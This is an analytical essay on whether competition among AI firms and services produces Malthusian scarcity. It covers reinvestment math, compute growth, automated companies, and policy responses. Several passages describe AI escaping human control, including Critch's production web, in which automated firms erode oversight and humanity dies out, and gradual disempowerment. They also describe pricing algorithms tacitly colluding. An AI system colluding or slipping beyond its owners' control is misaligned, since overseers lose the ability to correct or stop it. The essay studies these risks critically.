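Selection among AI products or firms leads to that condition only if four more things are true:

1. Numbers or capacity respond to surplus. When a program or firm earns more than it costs, someone makes more of it or enlarges it.
2. Some resource that every copy needs is scarce. Its supply can't grow as fast as the copies could.
3. Owners reinvest the surplus in more capacity and do not consume it.
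4. No rule caps growth.

The worlds that Hanson and Bostrom describe meet all four conditions, but an actual economy might not. Italian and French manufacturers only weakly met the condition that firms respond to surplus by growing, since the more profitable ones hardly grew faster than the rest. Lewontin's bacteria had no scarce resource, and the owner who goes on holiday does not reinvest.

A cap on growth works differently, because it creates a new asset. Suppose a city licenses only 1,000 taxis, and each earns $50 a day more than it costs to run. The cap keeps out other drivers who would compete that surplus away. If the licences are for sale, their price rises until it reflects the $50 a day, and a driver who has to rent one earns only a bare living. The cap protects the income of whoever held a licence when the city introduced the cap.

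Together, the four conditions produce Malthusian scarcity for whatever is multiplying, in this case AI systems or the firms that run them. They do not by themselves make any person poor.

### Zero profit and the customer's gain

In the textbook account of competition, new firms enter a market as long as they can earn more there than elsewhere, and the price falls until revenue just covers costs. Economists count the return investors could get elsewhere as a cost. If other investments pay 5 percent, a company with $1 million of servers that earns $50,000 a year makes zero economic profit, but its owners can still live on the $50,000.

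Customers may do very well even when sellers make no profit, so zero profit is not a sign of scarcity. It resembles the Malthusian condition only in that the typical company earns just enough to keep going. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $300 to have a contract translated, and a human translator charges $200, so the firm gains $100 per contract. Then a translation service appears that costs $2 per contract to run, and competition among its sellers pushes the price down to $2. The sellers only cover their costs, while the law firm now gains $298 per contract. The human translator, however, loses the work.

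Now suppose the service needs a chip that only one company can make. The sellers compete for chips, and the chip company raises its price until running the service costs $200 per contract, the most law firms will pay before they go back to human translators. The sellers still make zero profit. The law firm gains $100, as it did before the machine arrived, and the chip company collects the other $198.

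Sellers make zero profit in both cases. The price may have fallen to meet the cost, so that the gains go to customers, or the cost may have risen to meet the price, as it does in Malthus's model when a growing population bids for the same land. We therefore can't tell which is happening from low profits among AI companies, but we can tell from the prices of the resources they need. Customers also need money to spend, which depends on who owns what.

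### Two groups of firms

The reinvestment rate is the share of a firm's or owner's surplus that goes into growth. If a unit of compute (computing hardware and everything needed to run it) earns a yearly return r, a firm with reinvestment rate s grows by s × r a year.

Suppose that every unit of compute earns 20 percent a year. One group of firms, the reinvestors, puts everything back and grows by 20 percent. The other group, the payers, gives half the surplus to its owners and grows by 10 percent. The reinvestors start with 1 percent of all compute, so the payers have 99 times as much. Each year that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.10/1.20, and the groups draw level after

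t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.10) ≈ 53 years

The two groups are equally efficient and sell the same service at the same price. After a century the reinvestors have about 98 percent of the compute, and the market has selected only for the willingness to go without dividends.

This result supports the objection because it means reinvestment doesn't have to be common at the start. But the reinvestors' owners receive nothing for 53 years. Most people who own a company eventually want to live on its profits, or have heirs who do, and the advantage ends once one generation starts taking dividends.

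Some theory suggests that the firms that disappear are those that serve their owners well. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) describes a model by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving indefinitely. The dividend-maximising firms pay out enough that they keep only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of bad years eventually exhausts. If new firms follow sufficiently varied rules, then after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise the expected value of their dividends.

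Dutta and Radner's survivors can attract money from investors, which complicates the example. A shareholder who receives a $1,000 dividend from a payer can use it to buy shares in a reinvestor, so the money still goes into compute. Conversely, a reinvestor's shareholders can sell a few shares each year and spend the proceeds, even though the company pays no dividends. The Malthusian argument depends on the reinvestment rate for owners as a whole, which company accounts show only roughly.

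### What happens when compute is scarce

So far, both groups could buy as much compute as they wanted without raising its price. To see what scarcity changes, suppose a unit of compute costs $100 and earns $30 a year after running costs. A tenth of all units wear out each year, so a firm must spend $10 per unit on replacements. That leaves a surplus of $20, the same 20 percent as before. Reinvestors spend all $30 on hardware, while payers spend $20 and give their owners $10.

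The reinvestors start with one of the 100 units. Suppose the factories can make only ten new units a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. The firms have $2,010 to spend on new units ($30 from the reinvestors and $1,980 from the payers), so the price rises to $201. Replacing worn-out units now costs about $20 a year for each unit owned, and the return drops to about 5 percent.

As the reinvestors gain share, buyers spend more on the same ten units. When the groups hold equal shares, the price is $250 and the return is 2 percent. If the reinvestors owned everything, they would spend $3,000 a year on ten units at $300 each, and the return would be zero.

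The table compares this case with the original example and with one in which total compute can grow by 5 percent a year. In all three cases, the payers start with 99 units and pay out $10 per unit each year, which is $990 at the start.

| Supply of compute | Years until the groups are equal | Payers' compute at that point | Payers' yearly payout at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited at $100 a unit | 53 | about 15,200 units | about $152,000 |
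| Grows 5 percent a year | 71 | about 1,570 units | about $15,700 |
| Does not grow | 100 | 50 units | $500 |

The payers' share falls from 99 to 50 percent in every row, but their income falls only in the last row. With unlimited supply, their owners collect over 150 times as much as at the start. Frugal investors could therefore come to own nearly everything without making anyone else poorer. Others become poorer only if the total stops growing, or grows too slowly to make up for their smaller share, because then one owner's gain has to come out of what another owner has.

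Scarcity also slows selection. Higher hardware prices reduce the return on reinvestment, so the reinvestors take nearly twice as long to catch up with a fixed supply as with an unlimited one.

The reinvestors do not end up rich either. If a new unit still costs $100 to make and sells for $250, its maker collects $150 above cost. Economists call this excess over the cost of supplying a scarce thing a rent. On ten units the rent comes to $1,500, half of the $3,000 that all the firms bring in. If the reinvestors took over completely, the factory's owner would collect $2,000 in rent, or two thirds. The firms would then spend every dollar they earned on replacing machines, which would put them fully in the Malthusian condition. If electricity were the bottleneck instead of chips, the rent would go to whoever owned the power stations or the land under them. A reinvestor that foresaw this would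 do better to buy the factory than to buy more of its chips.

All this assumes that customers keep paying the same amount for an hour of compute. If total compute grows faster than demand, the price of using it falls, and the firms lose income to their customers as well as to their suppliers.

### Which investors the market keeps

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, give a more general account of which investors survive. They show that, under certain conditions, survival depends only on how patient investors are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their appetite for risk.

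In the version of the model that Blume and Easley set out in their survey, each investor chooses how much to consume at each date so as to maximise

U = E[ Σ βᵗ u(cₜ) ]

Here cₜ is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and E is an average over possible futures, each weighted by how likely the investor thinks it is. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 gives next year's satisfaction 95 percent of the weight of this year's.

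Suppose two investors have correct beliefs and differ only in patience, with β values of 0.97 and 0.95. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much. The patient investor saves more, and their consumption relative to the other's grows by a factor of 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, every year. If the two start with equal consumption, the patient investor accounts for about 89 percent of their combined consumption after a century. This resembles the race between reinvestors and payers, except that the patient investor also consumes.

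Beliefs matter because investors bet against each other. An investor who thinks a chip shortage is likely buys contracts that pay off in a shortage from someone who thinks it isn't, and over many such bets wealth moves towards whoever judges the odds better. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends this line of work to investors that follow learning algorithms. It shows that an investor's share of wealth can fall to zero even if the investor has "vanishing regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. This can happen because small shortfalls multiply. An investor that falls behind by an average of only 0.1 percent a round has, after 10,000 rounds, about 1/22,000 of the wealth it would have had by keeping up. A person whose investments did almost as well as an AI-run fund's could lose nearly all their share of the market in this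 way.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that investors live forever and that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a contract on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that the conclusions can fail when some of those contracts don't exist. Nobody can buy insurance today against the price of translation falling in 2045, so real markets are incomplete.

For the Malthusian question, the most important assumption is that total income has an upper bound. If the total is fixed, an investor whose share shrinks to nothing also has nothing left to consume. In a growing economy, an investor's consumption can rise even as their share shrinks to nothing. The impatient investor's consumption falls by about 2.1 percent a year relative to the patient one's, so if the patient investor's consumption grows by 3 percent a year, the impatient investor's still grows slightly.

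The model also has a fixed number of investors and no production. Wealth moves between investors, but nobody uses a surplus to make more investors or machines. The model can therefore support the claim that markets favour owners who save, but not that saving leads to a world full of copies.

Blume and Easley are themselves wary of biological comparisons. They leave imitation out of their models partly because people in developed financial markets trade much faster than they learn from one another. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, learning may be faster than trading. Markets for AI products could be similar, since a company can copy a rival's prompt in an afternoon, whereas the reinvestors needed half a century to catch up. Imitation could also work against the reinvestors if their owners see other companies paying dividends and want the same.

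### People and machines bidding for the same land

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask what would happen to people who live by working if machines could replace human labour entirely. Employers would have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so if machines kept getting cheaper, wages would fall too. Korinek and Stiglitz warn of a "Malthusian destiny" for humanity if more capable machines compete with people for scarce resources.

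Falling wages alone would not produce that outcome, because cheap machines also make goods cheap. Suppose a translator earns $100 a day and needs $60 a day to live. Of this, $40 goes on things that machines can make and $20 on the land and energy behind food, housing and heating. Machine work then becomes 60 percent cheaper. The translator's wage falls to $40, but the machine-made goods now cost only $16. If land and energy still cost $20, living costs $36 a day, which the lower wage just covers.

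But if data centres and factories bid for the same land and electricity, the $20 may become $30. Living then costs $46 a day, and a wage of $40 no longer covers it. Although machines have made almost everything cheaper, the translator is below subsistence because the few things machines can't make more of have become more expensive. The owner of the land receives 50% more than before.

In this last case, the word "subsistence" finally means what Malthus meant by it. In the others it applies to something else:

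| Case | Who earns only enough to continue | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms compete and compute is plentiful | The firms | Customers |
| AI firms compete for scarce chips | The firms | Owners of chip factories |
| Machines and people compete for land and energy | People with no income except wages, who may earn even less than they need | Owners of land and energy |

In all three cases, the last AI copy added earns about what it costs to run. Hanson's uploads would have to live on that amount. With a translation service, the seller just stops adding servers, and no one is deprived of anything. That would be different if services had interests of their own.

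Korinek and Stiglitz think the outcome can be avoided. They argue that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not discourage production. A tax on land rent is the standard example, since the amount of land stays the same however heavily a government taxes it. Such a tax would change who receives the rent, though it would not stop the machines from multiplying.

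### How fast compute was growing in 2026

Supply is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

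The capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had risen 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

These figures are good evidence that capacity responds to the prospect of profit. They are also evidence against a Malthusian limit at present, because computing power is doubling every nine months, far faster than land can expand in Malthus's model. Growth can't continue at this rate forever, since ten more years of it would multiply quarterly sales of computing power by about 9,500. It could end because factories and power stations can't keep up, or because customers have as much AI as they want, but the scarcity condition would be true only if there were a shortage of something the copies need.

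Shortages already exist, but investment can relieve them. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, rather than the factories that make the processors. Packaging plants take time to build, but competitors can build more of them, so an owner earns rent only until they catch up. Land and sites with enough electricity could stay scarce for longer.

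Some of the money is already going to the owners of what is scarce. Advisor Perspectives (2026) points out that spending by the big cloud companies is revenue for chipmakers such as Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Micron, and has raised the chipmakers' free cash flow, the cash left over after investment. The cloud companies' combined free cash flow had become negative by the second quarter of 2026. This fits the example in which the chip factory's owner prospers and the firms that buy from it do not. The fit is only partial because some of the chipmakers' revenue covers the cost of making the chips, and because the cloud companies were still highly profitable.

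Export controls are the closest thing in these figures to a rule that caps growth, and they restrict where chips go more than how many there are. They are also hard to enforce. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. A general cap on compute would give firms everywhere a similar reason to evade it, which would be strongest when the cap was doing the most to keep returns high.

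### Why a boom is not permanent reinvestment

The big technology companies look like extreme reinvestors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, uses Bloomberg figures to add up what Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend in future. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total and Meta for over $800 billion. The spending has pushed both into negative free cash flow.

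Epoch AI fitted curves to company accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent. On those trends, Alphabet's spending would have overtaken its cash flow around the start of 2027, and Meta's in the third quarter of that year. Spending had overtaken cash flow at both companies by October 2026, sooner than the trends suggested.

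In the example with two groups of firms, the reinvestors put back 100 percent of what they earned. A company with negative free cash flow invests more than 100 percent and has to cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares. This overspending makes the boom look like strong support for the reinvestment condition, but it is also the main reason to doubt that the boom can continue in this form. If spending and cash flow kept growing at the rates in Epoch's trends, spending would be about five times cash flow five years after the two were equal. Before then, either cash flow would have to grow much faster or lenders would refuse to cover the gap.

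Lenders and shareholders also provide money because they expect to get more back. A company that borrows $10 billion for a data centre has promised part of its future surplus to people who may spend it on anything they like. Oracle, the first of these companies to have negative free cash flow, expects it to be positive again in 2028, according to Stanciuc. Its managers are therefore planning to invest heavily for a period and then have cash to distribute.

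Investors can object before that. On October 30, 2026, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. One bad day doesn't show that investors will force the companies to cut back, but a company that needs outside money has to care what investors think, unlike the reinvestors in the example, who paid for everything themselves.

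The $3 trillion in commitments is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It combines $1.3 trillion of future leases with $1.9 trillion of other orders, and some of it is not for data centres. Some leases last 30 years, but they only oblige a company to keep paying for a building, whereas the Malthusian argument requires that the company be obliged to rent another one when the building makes money.

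Selection did not produce the boom either. The companies now spending more than they take in were known until recently for large free cash flow, and they changed their own behaviour within a few years. Frugal rivals did not displace them. In terms of the Price equation, this is a change within firms, not in which firms are most common. Managers made this change in three years and can reverse it in another three.

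Railways are the obvious precedent for the AI build-out. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment would reach 1.9 percent of American output in 2026. The last time a single new kind of infrastructure took a larger share was the railway boom of the late nineteenth century. Railway companies stopped building at that pace when new lines no longer looked profitable, before they had used up the country's land and steel. People have been using the track ever since.

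## Human owners and customers in an economy of automated firms

People ran the railway companies, so somebody could decide to stop laying track. A company run by AI services may have no director to consider whether it should stop.

Suppose the translation company replaces its staff one job at a time. One service quotes prices, another writes advertisements and a third does the accounts. Every Monday a timer calls a planning service, which reads the accounts and returns an order to rent more servers or fewer. Each service does its job and stops. None of them copies itself, so a ban on self-copying AI would not affect the company. But the company keeps running, and if the planning service is instructed to rent more servers whenever that would be profitable, the company grows for as long as it is. Like the wrapped translation program, the company as a whole is then an autonomous agent.

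### Companies that sell to one another

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries end up in a car that takes a child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive and finally the investors with software. The company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, build factories and even reach other planets without serving anybody.

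His simplest example has two companies. One builds mining robots from steel, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 5 tons of steel to build and produces 10 tons before it wears out. The companies can then double the number of robots in every generation without selling anything to a person, until they run short of ore or energy. The robots get copied, although none of them has to want copies. A human owner could stop the growth by removing 5 of every 10 tons of steel, which would leave only enough to replace each robot.

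Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies sell to people and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a human customer. Nobody has a reason to finance a loop that never pays anyone. He worries more about long chains, in which each company supplies something slightly different from what the next one needs. If each of 100 companies met the next one's needs only 99 percent as well as it could, and the losses multiplied, the final customer's needs would be met only about 37 percent as well as they could be. But at every link, a customer who gets the wrong goods can usually change suppliers. Alexander doesn't expect the scenario to happen, because he thinks superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build an economy around automated companies.

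### Automating one job at a time

In *Ascended Economy?*, owners remove people because it is profitable. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, adds that competition may leave owners little choice. In his scenario, software companies sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions and can do most of a manager's work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster than companies that wait for people. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. People enjoy cheap goods at first, but the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity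 dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Competitive pressure likewise leads the companies to the same outcome, whichever job they automate first.

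The production web's output grows, and the management software is copied from one company to the next. People have several chances to stop this. A manager can refuse the software but will fall behind. A board can order its company to slow down, but the boards in the story no longer understand what their companies are doing. In the version with automated banks, regulators demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time people appeal for a shutdown, governments could carry one out only through civil war.

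The weak point in Critch's story is its account of the owners. Critch writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as "maximizing production", but a company that maximized production regardless of profit would lose money, and rivals that watched their profits would outlast it. An owner with an obedient planning service could also order a dividend. The story therefore works only if the software serves its owners badly or owners keep giving up control because other owners do.

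The second possibility is that competition can reduce human oversight even when every service does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose the translation company's board reviews the planning service's orders every month, while a rival's board does so once a year, and the rival wins contracts because it can respond faster. Both boards might prefer monthly reviews, but a board that keeps them alone will lose contracts to the other. Competition explains less well why an owner would never take any money out of the company.

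### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because people can vote, strike, boycott a company or buy from another. It argues that a less visible reason matters more: institutions can't function without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced. A state that needs skilled workers and a willing army therefore has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

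AI could remove that reason without having any goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this only requires people and institutions to follow their ordinary incentives. A translation service that shuts down after every contract still takes away translators' power to strike. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI gives society less incentive to care about people and entrenches those who already hold power.

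The best evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or other outside income. These governments need less from their citizens, so they can be more independent of them. Norway shows that oil does not always have this effect, but it was a democracy before it found oil. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a best case in which the whole world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Norway's history suggests that people would do better to secure their claims on AI income while governments still need their work.

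Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because companies stop maintaining supply chains for customers who have little to spend. Only the absolute case resembles the Malthusian condition. Redistribution could prevent it, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

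In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, although people also respond to what they think is coming. Customers who expect a bank to fail can bring down even a sound one by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect to be replaced could similarly strike or change the government years before the software is ready.

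Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that governments with AI police could suppress protest. Both obstacles grow as automation spreads, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years, when a strike can still close a port, and weakens as machines take over labor and security.

### Taking the profits out

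A company that no person manages can still have human owners, and the money they spend on themselves can't be used to buy servers. The usual argument is that competition will therefore favour owners who don't spend. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect that after full automation, without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the long run. Today, they argue, a growing stock of machines makes workers scarcer and raises wages, which limits inequality, but this would stop once machines could do all the work.

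The payers in the reinvestment example lost ground because they always gave away half their surplus. An owner who only wants a fixed income does much better. Suppose someone owns $1 million of servers that earn 20 percent a year, and spends $50,000 a year on living. At first that is a quarter of the surplus. After t years the servers are worth, in millions of dollars,

K = 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.2^t

After 20 years, the owner who spends $50,000 a year has about $29 million, and that spending is less than 1 percent of the surplus. An owner who spent nothing would have about $38 million. However long they both continue, the first owner will have more than three quarters as much as the second. So competition need not eliminate owners who withdraw enough to live on.

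But this result depends on high returns. If servers earn 5 percent, the $50,000 uses up the whole surplus and the owner's holdings stop growing. At 4 percent, the owner has to sell servers to pay for food. Scarcity lowers returns, so the pressure to stop spending becomes severe as the economy approaches a Malthusian limit, and is worst for people who own little. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

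Owners might also lose their position even if they keep investing. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them with the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Most of the gains from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, went to newcomers. Millidge thinks AI will create new kinds of capital too, and that human investors will be unable to capture all the value it produces. If they lose even 1 percent of their share to independent AI agents in each round of growth, they will have about half of it left after 69 rounds.

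This argument assumes that someone gains what human owners lose. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who could keep their wealth and pass it on to their families. An autonomous agent with its own bank account could fill the industrialists' role, but a bounded service keeps nothing when it stops. In an economy of such services, value that one investor fails to capture goes to another investor, a customer or a company with human owners. Millidge considers agents with short-term goals relatively safe and thinks there is little economic reason to build fully independent ones. He wants humanity to keep a monopoly on long-term agency.

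Millidge's point about management applies even without independent agents. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and an investor with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. In most large companies the board decides on dividends, so a shareholder who wants cash has to persuade the directors to pay a dividend or sell some shares. If the board of the translation company has told the planning service to reinvest and then stopped monitoring it, the owners can legally replace the board but may never organise to do it.

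### Who the last customer is

Someone must ultimately want what companies produce, which is a good reason to doubt that automated companies would trade forever for no purpose. But they could still trade for a long time before anyone uses what they make. The owner of the steel and robot companies might let them double for 30 generations because a larger stock of robots can later build more houses. In the meantime, the companies buy from each other, and their accounts look like those of any growing business. If the owner always has a reason to wait one more generation, the robots will never build the houses.

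The final customer doesn't have to be an ordinary person either. Most people can spend because they earn wages, so if machines took over their jobs, companies would sell more to the owners of machines and to governments. Ten billionaires who want private space stations can provide as much demand as a million families who want kitchens. Alexander imagines an economy so large relative to its human population that companies ship glacier water from Pluto to people who have run out of other things to buy. But even the very rich might eventually want nothing more, and companies that served only people would then stop growing for lack of demand. Further growth would require owners who want growth for its own sake, or companies that no owner can stop.

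AI may also make the purchases. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what economics implies about AI systems that buy and sell for people. No one can specify all their preferences in advance, so an AI shopper will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If many shoppers make independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if a million shoppers run on the same model and all favour the same seller, the mistakes add up, and that seller expands even though its customers would have preferred another. People then still pay for everything, but their preferences no longer control what companies make.

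### What the law lets an automated firm own

Lawmakers could try to keep wealth in human hands by restricting what AI systems may own. At the end of 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that AI agents still lacked an identity and registration system like those for people and companies, and described two ways to create one.

Under the first, every agent that makes contracts would be registered to a person or company that answers for what it does. This keeps a human owner involved, but the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. It also usually holds an employer to a deal only if the person who made it had actual or apparent authority, and an agent's authority is hard to determine if its only instruction is to make a million dollars.

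The second option is to make agents legal persons, as the law did with corporations, so that others can sue them directly. Each agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize. This settles who pays damages, but it does so by creating an owner with no rent to pay, no children and no retirement to save for. That owner could reinvest all its profits indefinitely, and unlike the aristocrats' rivals, it would not be human. For the Malthusian question, registering agents to human owners is clearly safer.

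A ban on AI ownership would not affect the automated translation company, however, because the corporation itself owns the servers and its AI services own nothing. Alexander imagines a ride-sharing app that would be even harder to regulate. It takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running as long as drivers, passengers and computer owners found it worthwhile. Governments could still regulate it by taxing or prosecuting all these people, although shutting it down would be difficult.

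A law aimed at companies could require them to have human directors, pay out part of their profits or pay a tax on capital. Competition between countries limits how much any of these can achieve. If only one country required automated companies to pay out half their surplus, companies elsewhere could reinvest more and would outgrow its own. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would have to be global. Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI ownership among their proposals but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more income a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it. A country can tax land and power sites more freely because they cannot move abroad.

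Competition between companies may weaken. Economists attribute the limits on a firm's size partly to the difficulty of coordinating people, who communicate slowly and sometimes shirk. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents may have neither problem, and they cite a model in which many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few huge ones as coordination costs fall. They also report that pricing algorithms have learned, in experiments and in real markets, to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

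Less competition would weaken the Malthusian argument, since in Hanson's scenario wages fall to the minimum only if uploads can't collude. A company with no rivals stops adding servers well before its profits reach zero, because more output would lower its price too much. Its owners keep the surplus, and fewer copies of the service run. But a company that dominates several industries is also harder for a government to tax or refuse, so less competition could make humans more likely to lose influence even as it makes scarcity less likely.

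### What a collective decision would have to achieve

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is his historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land and so had larger populations. They won the fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer.

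Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or an advantage for defenders so large that a community can ignore its competitors. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, then

P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

Here E is an evolutionary future, G is a world government, C is strong coordination and D is a strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". If the three probabilities on the right are 80, 75 and 70 percent, an evolutionary future has at least a 42 percent chance, assuming humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. Assadi argues that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger, though he doesn't defend any particular numbers.

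The formula's figure may be too high if competition can be weak for other reasons. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks harms their economies, yet these countries have survived. He replies that such choices may be possible only for now, because most people live far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every economically harmful custom. If growth and invention slowed, competition would have more time to do so.

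To prevent Malthusian scarcity among automated companies, a collective decision would only have to break one of its four conditions, for example by capping total computing power. But the cap would have to cover every country where companies could build, and last as long as breaking it was profitable. Small groups have managed something similar. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

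States have more trouble binding themselves, because no court can force them to keep a promise. Assadi discusses a proposal for each country to deposit money and lose it if it cheats. Whether this deters cheating depends as much on inspection as on the size of the deposit. Suppose a country could gain $30 billion by secretly exceeding its share of computing power. A deposit of slightly more than $30 billion would remove the temptation if the other countries were certain to notice, but the deposit would have to exceed $60 billion if they had only a 50% chance of noticing.

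A world government could enforce a cap directly, but Assadi warns that it could also become a global tyranny, with no free country left to show its subjects an alternative. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation would make this danger worse, because the government would not need its subjects' labour.

If defence has a strong advantage over attack, countries don't need to reach an agreement. A country whose owners spend their profits could let a neighbour's automated companies grow much faster and still keep its own land and power stations. It might earn more by renting them out as the neighbour ran short. This lasts only as long as the neighbour can't take the land by force. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, possibly including the Andaman Islanders, kept their way of life while farmers spread across the continents, because the farmers did not yet have ships that could reach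 them.
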